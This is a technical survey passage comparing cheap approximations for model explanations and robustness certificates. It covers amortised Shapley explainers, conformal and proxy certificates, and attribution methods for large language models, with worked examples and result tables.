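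The bound also depends on F, which nobody knows for a real model. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth distribution to the fidelities they sampled. They don't know the worst fidelity either, so they substitute the lowest one they found or the required threshold. The resulting probability is therefore an estimate rather than a guarantee. For uniform sampling with 10,000 features and 10,000 queries, it was 1.000, while a different approximation, which extrapolates from the two lowest sampled fidelities, gave 0.07. The calculation above for 100 features suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth.

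An error this rare may not matter to a bank that only wants to reuse explanations, because ordinary applicants would seldom land in the bad corner, though they would do so more often if their features tend to move together. But the explanation is then reliable only at typical points in the cube, and a user who needs it to hold everywhere needs more information about the model. If the model has a known Lipschitz constant L and the explanation is exact at the input, the error stays within a tolerance t up to a distance of t / (‖α‖ + L), where α is the vector of the explanation's weights. This bound takes no queries and holds at every point within that distance, but the distance can be much smaller than necessary. In the loan example it is 10 / (3 + 3), or about 1.7 in a straight line.

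### Reuse on images and credit data

On ImageNet, Dhurandhar and colleagues certified LIME and SHAP explanations of a standard network's predictions for five images. Their strategies mostly agreed with the optimizer and ran much faster, and the adaptive strategy worked best. The correct half-widths are unknown here, so this agreement is the only evidence of accuracy. To save time, they ran LIME with only 10 samples per image, so the LIME explanations they certified were much cruder than usual.

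The test on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications with 23 features and fewer than 7,000 training rows, more closely resembles a bank's problem. Dhurandhar and colleagues picked a row at random, computed and certified its LIME explanation, and removed that row and all others the explanation covered, repeating this until no rows were left. They needed about a tenth as many explanations as there were rows, and under 20% of the queries LIME would have used. On average, the reused explanations met the required fidelity of 0.75.

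Two choices made the saving look larger. First, a row counted as covered if the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the cube, so the certificate did not strictly apply to it. With a threshold of 80%, almost no row covered any other, because 7,000 rows are spread thinly over 23 dimensions. Second, the comparison assumed LIME's default of 5,000 queries per explanation. Twenty percent of that is 1,000, the number LIME used in the other tests on this dataset, so most of the saving would disappear against that baseline. Reuse should work better for a bank with millions of similar applicants.

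### Training a network to explain

An amortised explainer does not need a nearby row with a finished explanation. Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP learns Shapley values without ever seeing one. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, give its training loss as the average, over inputs x and random feature sets S, of

[ v(S) − Σ φ(i, x) ]²

Here v(S) is the change in the model's output when the features in S switch from their reference values to the input's own. The sum is over the explainer's values φ for the features in S. FastSHAP draws the sets with KernelSHAP's probabilities, so the values that minimize the loss for each input are the Shapley values, by the theorem that KernelSHAP relies on. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each input, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all of them.

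Suppose the network's first guess for the refused applicant is −8 for income, −14 for savings and −6 for debt. These add up to −28, but the score is 40 points below the reference. FastSHAP spreads the missing −12 equally, which gives −12, −18 and −10. The average squared error over the six sets of one or two features is then 69.3. The true Shapley values, −10, −20 and −10, give the minimum error, 66.7.

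Another approach is to train the network directly on rough explanations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes one such method, stochastic amortization, from Ian Covert and colleagues. It runs a sampling method briefly on each training input and trains the network to predict the result. This works because a network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets. If sampling gives −30 for one applicant's savings and −10 for a nearly identical applicant's, the best single prediction for both is −20. Averaging over many similar inputs therefore cancels random errors, but not systematic errors in the sampling method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 12 random feature orders per training input, or 697 evaluations for a dataset with 58 features.

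### The break-even point for a physics model

Stiller and colleagues built OperatorSHAP, a FastSHAP-style explainer for neural operators, which are networks that predict how a physical system such as a fluid will evolve. The inputs are measurements on a grid, and the explainer shows how much each region contributed to the prediction at a chosen point. It works on grids of different sizes without retraining. Each explanation takes one run of the explainer and two of the model. On two problems with 256 regions, sampling methods took about 950 and 3,600 times as long to match its fit.

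Training is the main expense. The explainer trained on 4,220 inputs for up to 300 rounds. If each input gets 256 feature sets per round, that comes to 324 million model evaluations. Against a sampling method that uses 1,024 evaluations per explanation, the break-even point is

m* = 324,000,000 / (1,024 − 2) ≈ 317,000 explanations

It falls to about 9,900 against one that uses 32,768. Stiller and colleagues report break-even points between 11,000 and 370,000, depending on the problem and the competing method. They concede that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

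The table shows the median error relative to a reference that used 300,000 evaluations per explanation. KernelSHAP used 1,024 evaluations for 64 regions and 2,048 for 1,024 regions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

| Problem | Regions | OperatorSHAP | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (one-dimensional flow) | 64 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
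| Burgers equation | 1,024 | 48% | 2,808% | 32% |
| Shallow water | 64 | 9% | 26% | 73% |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 53% | 920% | 53% |
| Flow around a cylinder | 64 | 32% | 13% | 42% |

OperatorSHAP's errors are modest on two of the problems with 64 regions but large with 1,024. KernelSHAP does far worse there because it has only two samples for each unknown value. Integrated gradients is a stronger alternative, since it needs no training and took less than twice as long as OperatorSHAP on the problems where the two fitted the model equally well. However, it needs access to the model's gradients and returns zero for every region when the output is a yes-or-no decision.

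### Heartbeats and court cases

In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain classifications of electrocardiograms by scoring the named parts of a heartbeat, such as the sharp spike when the ventricles contract. Their full method is slow because it generates a realistic replacement for each part it treats as absent, so they trained two faster networks. Faithfulness in the table is the rank correlation between the scores and the model's actual response to replacing each part.

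| Method | Median time per heartbeat | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full computation | 12.55 s | 0.828 |
| Network trained on full explanations | 0.035 s | 0.776 |
| FastSHAP-style network | 0.006 s | 0.556 |

The network trained on full explanations loses little faithfulness and is still more faithful than KernelSHAP, which scored 0.662. It needs 400 to 1,000 full explanations as training targets. Each takes 12.55 seconds to compute, so 1,000 take about three and a half hours. The network can't save time overall until it has explained at least as many heartbeats as it had training targets. The FastSHAP-style network is six times faster but less faithful than KernelSHAP.

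*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra evaluations of the original model. It fits one additive model to predictions that the original model has already made, hiding random features during training so that the additive model can make reasonable predictions from any subset of features. A feature's importance is its term in the additive model. For a language model that predicts the outcome of court appeals, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds without a GPU, and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation, so Rule of Thumb was faster even for a single case.

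Rule of Thumb, however, measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the output, while SHAP measures how the output changes when the feature changes, so the two can disagree. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. Rule of Thumb can also assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Because the fitted model is additive, savings of 5 in the loan example would have the same importance for an applicant with no debt as for one who owes 20.

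Rawal and colleagues argue that auditors often want predictiveness. They tested models designed to discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in at least 89% of cases. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5% of cases in all but one of the ten experiments.

### Errors without a warning

The main objection to amortised explainers is that they can be wrong about an unusual input with no sign of the error. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a language model classified a pizza review as negative, but the amortised explainer missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". A trained network gives the same answer every time, so it has no spread between runs to report, as a sampling method does.

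Checking that the values add up to the right total doesn't reveal a bad explanation, because FastSHAP forces them to add up. Menadjiev and colleagues' FastSHAP-style network always gave the right total, yet on artificial signals its faithfulness was −0.18, so its ranking was slightly worse than a random one. They suspected that training and testing had removed parts of the signal in different ways, but matching the two made no difference.

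Monteiro Paes and colleagues flag doubtful explanations and use more computation on them. One warning score measures how much 20 explainers trained with different random seeds disagree. Another comes from a network trained to predict the explainer's error. On census data, the half of the inputs with the lowest warning scores had an average squared error below 0.003, compared with 0.014 for all inputs. On news articles the difference was much smaller, with an error of 0.025 for that half and 0.032 for all inputs.

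Inputs with high scores get a weighted average of the learned explanation and a sampled one, with the weight chosen on separate data. On two of the four datasets, the sampled explanations were worse than the learned ones, so switching to them raised the error, while averaging the two lowered it.

This precaution delays the break-even point only moderately. In the earlier example of a bank whose explainer breaks even after about 100,100 inputs, running another 1,000 evaluations on each of the most doubtful 20% of inputs would raise the average from 1 evaluation per input to 201 and the break-even point to about 125,000 inputs.

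However, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the warning scores on held-out rows from the same datasets, not on inputs unlike the training data. A network that predicts errors may fail on the same unusual inputs as the explainer, and 20 explainers trained on the same data can give similar wrong answers. A bank can check any single explanation by hiding random sets of features and comparing the model's output with the sum of the values, but this requires new model evaluations and may not show whether the explanation is accurate. In the loan example, the average squared error was 69.3 for the network's estimate and 66.7 for the true Shapley values, so the test would barely distinguish them.

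## The case for cheap certificates that hold on average

A network that predicts certificates can be wrong without warning, just like one that predicts explanations. But its owner can measure how often it errs on held-out inputs and use the result to limit its error rate on future ones. Some researchers argue that this guarantee is enough for many users of certificates. Randomized smoothing runs the model thousands of times on every input in case an adversary has altered it, although most inputs to real systems are clean. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls this "especially wasteful" and suggests certificates that need less computation for jobs that can tolerate a few errors, such as auditing large datasets or screening high volumes of content.

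### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses held-out data to choose a safety margin that keeps the failure rate on new data below a set level. Suppose the bank has a fast way to estimate p, the share of noisy copies of an application that receive the same decision. Smoothing converts p into a certified radius, so an estimate that is too high gives a radius that is too large. The bank takes nine applications that it did not use to build the estimator, measures p on each with many samples, and subtracts the result from the fast estimate. In order, the nine errors are

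−0.03, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09

If the bank accepts a failure rate of 20%, it takes the eighth smallest error, 0.05, and subtracts it from every future estimate. A corrected estimate is then too high only if the original estimate was too high by more than 0.05.

If the next applicant comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten errors. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains this by noting that the new case has "no special status" among the held-out ones. The new error exceeds 0.05 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10.

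For n held-out errors and a failure rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. The extra 1 accounts for the new case. Nine errors are too few for a failure rate of 5%, because k would be 10. The bank would need at least 19 errors.

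The guarantee does not require a good estimator, but a poor one needs a larger margin. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on the calibration and test scores being exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and not on the model being correct. However, *Robust Validation* (2020) warns that the guarantee fails even if only the mix of inputs changes.

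The 20% is also an average over all the sets of applications the bank might have held out. With only nine held-out applications, the true failure rate could easily be from 8% to 32%, while with 999 it would usually be between 19% and 21%.

### RRISE

In RRISE, Park and colleagues use conformal calibration and predict smoothing's votes instead of collecting them for each new image. They run the original classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record each class's share of the votes. They then copy the classifier and retrain only its last layer to predict these shares from the clean image. For a new image, one run of the retrained copy gives a class and an estimate, q, of that class's share.

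The calibration follows the bank example, except that Park and colleagues subtract a lower confidence bound on the true share instead of a direct measurement. This gives a single offset, δ, for all future images:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(q − δ)

There is no certificate if q − δ is 1/2 or less. With σ = 0.25, q = 0.95 and δ = 0.02, the radius is 0.37, compared with 0.41 without the offset.

The table compares RRISE with ordinary smoothing that uses 10,000 samples per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a method classifies correctly and certifies with a radius above zero. The last four columns give the offset RRISE needs for each permitted failure rate.

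| Dataset | Certified accuracy, sampling | Certified accuracy, RRISE | Offset at 25% | Offset at 10% | Offset at 5% | Offset at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 87.63% | 87.44% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

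RRISE stays within 0.84 percentage points of sampling on all four datasets, using one evaluation instead of 10,000. But Park and colleagues allowed both methods a failure rate of 25%, while the usual rate for smoothing is 0.1%. Sampling loses little at the stricter rate. For an image that receives 95% of 10,000 votes, the radius shrinks by about 3%. With RRISE, lowering the rate to just 1% raises the CIFAR-10 offset from 0.02 to 0.40, which would shrink the radius in the example above from 0.37 to 0.03. The offset has to cover all but the largest 1% of the network's errors, and RRISE subtracts it from every estimate, including the accurate ones.

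The certified accuracies also seem to leave out the offset. Park and colleagues report 33.91% for CIFAR-100 at all four failure rates, but an offset of 0.57 or 0.76 would leave every estimate below one half. The true gap at a 25% failure rate may be larger than 0.84 points. At a 1% failure rate, RRISE could certify almost nothing on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

RRISE's break-even point of 50,000 to 100,000 queries applies only against smoothing with a fixed 10,000 samples. It takes longer against methods that adapt the number of samples to the input. On CIFAR-10, the break-even point is about 210,000 queries against a method that averages 2,400 evaluations per image, and 180,000 against one that averages 2,800. (Park and colleagues quote these break-even points beside stricter settings that use 5,883 and 7,281 evaluations, for which the formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000.)

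Nearly all the training compute goes to the noisy copies, and RRISE may not need so many. Cutting the copies per training image from 10,000 to 500 left certified accuracy almost unchanged, at 70.38% on CIFAR-10 and 33.81% on CIFAR-100. If the offsets also stay about the same, the break-even point against 10,000-sample smoothing would fall to a few thousand queries.

Park and colleagues prove that, for a new input from the same distribution as the held-out ones, q − δ exceeds the true share of votes with probability at most 25%, or whatever rate the user sets. The rate applies to all inputs, including those that receive no certificate. If only 40% of inputs received one, a failure rate of 25% would allow more than half of the certificates to overstate the radius.

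The guarantee also does not cover inputs that an adversary has already altered, because they do not come from the same distribution as the held-out inputs. An adversary could search for a small change that makes the network overestimate q. This attack would not work against ordinary smoothing, whose certificates are valid for any input the system receives. Even when the input is unaltered, RRISE certifies the smoothed classifier, not the network that now makes the predictions. RRISE is therefore better suited to measuring how robust a classifier is on ordinary inputs than to defending it.

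### Proxy certificates

A group at the CISPA security center and the University of Cologne has developed guarantees that hold on average even when inputs are altered. The group first worked on predicting a set of labels that contains the true one even under attack, which used to require running the model on about 10,000 noisy copies of each input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to 150 on CIFAR-10, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced it to one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by the same three researchers, applies the idea to certificates.

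Their proxy certificate is a simple test. It adds noise to the input once, runs the classifier, and approves the prediction if the classifier's score for that class is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred held-out images, which don't need labels. Approving an image that has a full certificate is never an error. Approving one without a full certificate might be, so they count these approvals and choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

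(1 + approvals without a full certificate) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted rate

The permitted rate for these clean images has to be stricter than the user's target, because an adversary will try to make false approvals more likely. By the smoothing theorem, a change of length r can raise the probability of any outcome under noise by only a limited amount. For a target of 5%, the permitted rate is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(5%) − r/σ )

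With σ = 0.5, the permitted rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at a radius of 0.5. With 499 held-out images, the threshold can let through 12 images without a full certificate at the smaller radius, but only one at the larger. At a radius of 0.75 the permitted rate is 0.08%. No threshold satisfies the condition there, because the added 1 alone contributes 0.2%, so the proxy approves nothing. It would need about 1,200 held-out images before it could approve any image.

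### Certification-only and end-to-end savings

The group tested the proxy on ImageNet with a standard network, ResNet-50, at a radius of 0.14 and a target of 5%. In the fallback version, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs certified | Evaluations for the label | Evaluations for the certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
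| Full smoothing | Per input | 70.06% | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | Average | 56.11% | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | Average | 72.35% | 50 | 779 | 829 |

The 1,950-fold saving counts only the certificate. The smoothed classifier also takes a vote among 50 noisy copies of the input to choose the label, and the proxy does not change this step. The total therefore falls from 2,000 evaluations to 51, a 39-fold saving. The saving could not exceed 40-fold even if the certificate took no computation, because the 50 evaluations for the vote would remain.

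A 39-fold reduction in evaluations is still large. Setting the proxy's threshold requires running the full certificate on 500 held-out images, which takes a million evaluations, but the proxy saves that many after about 513 inputs. RRISE needs many more inputs to make up for its setup because it requires noisy copies of the whole training set.

At this radius, the proxy alone certified and correctly classified 48.5% of images, compared with 41.2% for Hu and colleagues' largest Lipschitz network, although that network gives an exact guarantee from a single evaluation.

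The case for the fallback version is weaker. Its apparent gain of 2.29 points in certified inputs over full smoothing is exactly the share of inputs that the proxy approved and the full certificate did not. Its total of 829 evaluations also assumes that the proxy rejects 39.9% of inputs, but the proxy's result in the table implies 43.9%, which would bring the total to about 907. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy rejects 75% of inputs and the total rises to 1,512, saving only a quarter of the evaluations.

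Early stopping can save more than this while keeping the guarantee for each input. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it made ImageNet certification about five times as fast, although they started from a budget of 100,000 samples, which leaves more room for savings. The two methods can also be combined by using early stopping on the inputs that the proxy rejects.

Two variants change the balance between calibration and later computation. The one with heavier calibration runs 20,000 noisy copies of each held-out image to estimate the proxy's approval rate on that image, instead of using a single draw. On a vision transformer at a radius of 0.5, this variant raised the share of images certified from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for full smoothing. At a radius of 0.75, it certified 38.9%, while the standard proxy approved no images.

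The lighter variant takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy run, so each input needs only one evaluation. On CIFAR-10 images attacked within a radius of 0.12, it certified 39.5%, compared with 44.9% for the standard proxy. However, the label depends on a single random draw, so the same image can get a different label the next time.

### What the proxy guarantee covers

With a target of 5%, an adversary can change the prediction and still have the proxy approve it on at most 5% of inputs, on average. This holds even if the adversary alters every input, as long as each change stays within the radius. The adversary may know the model's weights and the original input, but not the noise the system will add. The guarantee covers a single draw of noise, so an adversary who can submit the same image repeatedly has more than one chance to succeed.

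The unaltered inputs must come from the same distribution as the held-out images, which must not be in the classifier's training data. An adversary may therefore alter images but not choose which ones arrive, for example by sending only the kinds of images on which the proxy is often wrong. If the mix of inputs changes, the operator can recalibrate by running the full certificate on a few hundred recent inputs.

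As in the bank example, the 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. The researchers calibrated the proxy on CIFAR-10 with 500 random sets of 500 images each. At a radius of zero, where the permitted rate is the full 5%, the share of images approved without a full certificate averaged 5.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. Roughly half of the sets therefore exceeded 5%, mostly by a point or less.

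The errors also vary between classes. At a radius of 0.12, about 12% of the approved cats and deer had no full certificate, compared with 4% of the approved ships. Errors were most common just above the threshold, at 10% to 11% of images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, and fell to 0.1% among the tenth of images with the highest scores. An operator could set a separate threshold for each class, but would then need more held-out images to calibrate them.

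## The case for approximation in large language models

Most of the models discussed so far are small enough that a few thousand evaluations are only an inconvenience, but a single evaluation of a large language model is already a big computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, so a 1,000-token prompt takes about 16 trillion operations, compared with four operations for the loan model.

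Long inputs make this worse. If each of 1,000 words counts as a feature, there are 499,500 pairs of words and about 8 trillion groups of five, and any of them could matter jointly. The output is also free text instead of a score. Researchers usually turn it into a number by measuring how the log-probability of the model's original response changes when they alter the prompt. If removing a passage lowers the log-probability by 3, the response has become about 20 times less likely.

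The exact methods offer little help. Verifiers already struggle with small vision transformers, and attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. LIME and SHAP still work, but they typically need thousands of model evaluations per sentence. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains an amortised explainer to predict LIME and SHAP word scores, but reports tests only on BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

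Researchers who work on larger models mostly give up guarantees and look for structure that lets them run the model fewer times. They expect a response to depend on a few parts of the prompt, they group words into sentences or passages, and they use the model's attention weights and gradients. They judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output on altered prompts.

### A few important combinations

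*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment model scores it +2. Hiding only "never" or only "fails" leaves a criticism, which scores −2, and hiding both leaves praise, which scores +2. Adding either word therefore raises the score by 4 if the other is visible and lowers it by 4 if not. These effects average to zero, so each word has a Shapley value of zero, although together they decide the sentiment.

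SPEX describes the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each combination T of the n words:

F(T) = (1/2^n) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

The sum runs over every set S of visible words, and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are visible. For "never" and "fails" together, all four terms equal +2, so the coefficient is 2. Every other coefficient is zero, so this coefficient alone reproduces the model's behavior exactly.

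A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 coefficients, one for each combination of words. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words. It runs the model on 256 carefully chosen masks, and a short calculation turns the outputs into 256 sums, with each coefficient contributing to exactly one. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, SPEX identifies its combination by switching a chosen group of words in every mask, hiding the visible ones and revealing the hidden ones. The coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of the switched words.

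With eight words, three such switches are enough to identify a single word, because three yes-or-no answers distinguish eight possibilities. To identify combinations of up to five words, SPEX chooses the groups with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. It repeats the process with three independent sets of masks, so that coefficients that share a sum in one set usually separate in another. In total it needs about

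3 × 2^8 × 5 × log₂ n

evaluations, which is about 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. Ten times as many features therefore take only half as many evaluations again.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small sentiment classifier and on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B. They measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts when random words or sentences are hidden. SPEX scored up to 20% higher than methods that give each feature a separate value. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way combination SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

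*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses another regularity to reduce the number of evaluations. When a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. On 20 texts and captioned images, over 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one feature from an important combination were also important. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and reads the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' fidelity. Tree MSR uses the same idea for Shapley values.

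ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the evaluations on a BERT-type sentiment classifier and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The time fell by a factor of only about three for the classifier and five for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be larger for models that are slower to run.

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX on two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Across all their tests, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear model. But they used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n evaluations for an input of n words. For a 512-word text, that is 9,216 to 36,864 evaluations, which is still far too many for routine use.

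An explanation with high fidelity on random masks can still be wrong about what a user wants to know, such as the effect of removing one sentence from the real prompt. In a 1,000-word text, nearly every random mask hides between 450 and 550 words, so R² measures how well the explanation predicts the model's response to text with about half its words missing. Kang and colleagues add that SPEX can fail if the important combinations are not sparse, and that people find long lists of interactions slow to interpret.

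### Which passages an answer depends on

When a model answers a question from a set of documents, the user may only want to know which passages the answer came from. The direct method, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures the change in the answer's log-probability. This takes 12 removals for 12 passages and 1,000 for 1,000 sentences.

AttriBoT, a 2025 method by Fengyuan Liu, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, approximates these values with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists its shortcuts as caching, hierarchical attribution and proxy models. Caching works because a language model processes text from left to right, so its stored results for the text before a removed passage remain valid. With 12 passages of equal length, the model processes 66 passages in total instead of 132. Hierarchical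 attribution removes large blocks first, then smaller parts of the blocks that matter. If 100 sentences are divided equally into ten paragraphs and only one paragraph matters, this takes 20 removals instead of 100. A proxy model replaces the original with one that needs less computation, which helps only if both rely on the same passages.

Leave-one-out can miss a source when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −1 if at least one of the passages is present and −9 if both are missing. Removing either passage alone leaves the log-probability at −1, so both passages score zero.

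ContextCite, a 2024 method from MIT, handles this case better. It removes random subsets of the passages, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a sparse linear model, much as LIME does. If each passage has a 50% chance of being present, the other duplicate is missing half the time, so each of the two gets an average effect of 4. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a later paper from the same group, uses 32 to 256 evaluations per example for this kind of surrogate.

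Their newer method, AT2, almost eliminates these evaluations by using attention weights. A language model contains many attention heads, and as it writes each token, every head assigns weights to the earlier tokens. Averaging these weights gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others, because many heads do work that has little to do with the source of an answer. AT2 therefore learns a separate coefficient θ for each head:

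score of a passage = Σ θ(head) × attention from that head to the passage

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns only 1,024 numbers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals for each, or about 64,000 evaluations in all. Computing the scores for a new answer then took less than half the time of one evaluation. Methods that remove passages needed at least 32 evaluations for similar performance, which puts the break-even point at

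m* = 64,000 / (32 − 0.5) ≈ 2,030 answers

The amortised explainers for physics models needed at least 11,000. AT2's coefficients also worked nearly as well when trained on a general instruction dataset as when trained on the task itself, so one training run can serve many tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved a model's answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, by using AT2 to discard less important passages and having the model answer again.

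Like other amortised explainers, AT2 needs new training for each new model and gives no warning when its scores are wrong. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which providers of closed models usually do not offer.

### Estimating every removal at once

In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues proved that the number of evaluations for leave-one-out need not depend on the number of passages. Their method can partly remove a passage by scaling down the model's attention to it, using a weight w(i) that runs from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed). The answer's log-probability then becomes a smooth function φ(w), which a Taylor expansion can approximate. One backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, gives the linear term for every passage at once.

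The higher-order terms also contain interactions between passages, and there are too many to compute. With 1,000 passages, the third-order term alone has a billion entries. But leave-one-out needs only the entries in which a passage is combined with itself, and random numbers can isolate these.

Suppose the table of second-order coefficients for two passages has 3 and 2 for the passages themselves and 1 for their interaction. The method picks a random sign for each passage, multiplies each column by its passage's sign, adds up each row, and multiplies each sum by the sign of that row's passage. If both signs are positive, the results are 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 2 = 3. If the second sign is negative, they are 3 − 1 = 2 and −(1 − 2) = 1. The averages are 3 and 2, so the interaction cancels out. The real algorithm uses random complex numbers instead of signs, which extends the method to higher orders,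 and it computes exact values for the passages with the noisiest estimates.

With 99% probability, all the estimates are within an error proportional to ε, using a number of evaluations proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

or n, if that is smaller. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations, whereas ordinary sampling takes four times as many. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that relies on the same kinds of derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor. Each of these evaluations computes several orders of derivatives, so it takes longer than an ordinary run of the model.

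The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. If ‖T_r‖ is the overall size of the order-r coefficients, stability requires

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

for every positive B and every order r, where α(B) does not grow with the number of passages. Interactions among many passages must therefore fade quickly. Nobody has proved this for a real language model.

The evidence so far comes from one prompt. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 12 short passages and a question that only the seventh could answer. They evaluated the seventh passage exactly and applied their algorithm to the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured. This is consistent with stability, but only for passages that hardly mattered. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing all 12 passages one by one may have been faster. The method would be more useful for prompts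 with thousands of passages, but stability remains untested at that scale.

### Attributing an output to parts of the model

Some researchers want to know which parts of the model, rather than which parts of the prompt, produced an output. The standard method, activation patching, overwrites the output of one attention head or neuron and measures how the model's prediction changes. Each component takes one evaluation, so testing all 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a single prompt would take about 460,000 evaluations.

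Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. The estimated effect of changing a component's activation from a to a′ is

(a′ − a) × the gradient of the output with respect to a

Estimating an effect from the gradient works well if the output changes in a nearly straight line. Suppose the output is min(a, 1) and a is 3. Setting a to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

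*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) introduces a method meant to reduce such errors. The method starts from the direction in the last layer that raises the score of the chosen token and carries it backward through the network, replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one. For some steps, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the gradient. In the example, the ratio is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation of 3 gives the correct effect, 1. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

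On a set of short factual prompts, the approximation took 5 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15 for activation patching. On longer reading-comprehension prompts, it took 129 seconds instead of 5,371, about one fortieth of the time.

Jantsch and colleagues also checked the results against exact patching, scoring all 1,024 heads on 200 sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads, and their scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. A researcher could therefore use the fast method to choose a few dozen heads and patch only those exactly, which would take far fewer than 1,024 evaluations.

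Its advantage over simpler methods varies. On the factual prompts, it scored 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching, on a measure that combines how well a method's top-ranked components preserve the prediction with how much removing them damages it. On the sentences about two people, it scored 86.9 and attribution patching scored 84.4, but ranking heads by activation size scored higher than both, at 92.9. The method also misses components that work by suppressing rival tokens, because it traces only the chosen token's score.

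### Certificates for changed words

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to numbers, but such noise can't be added to words, so text certificates measure distance by the number of words an adversary changes. One common version, RanMASK, hides random words in many copies of the text, classifies each copy, and takes a vote.

Suppose each copy keeps s of the n words and an adversary changes d of them. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

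Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Copies that show none of the changed words are the same as before, so no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the votes. The prediction is safe if the top class leads every rival by more than 2Δ. If a text has 20 words and each copy keeps four, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. A vote of 95% to 5% gives a lead of 0.90, which certifies two changed words but not three.

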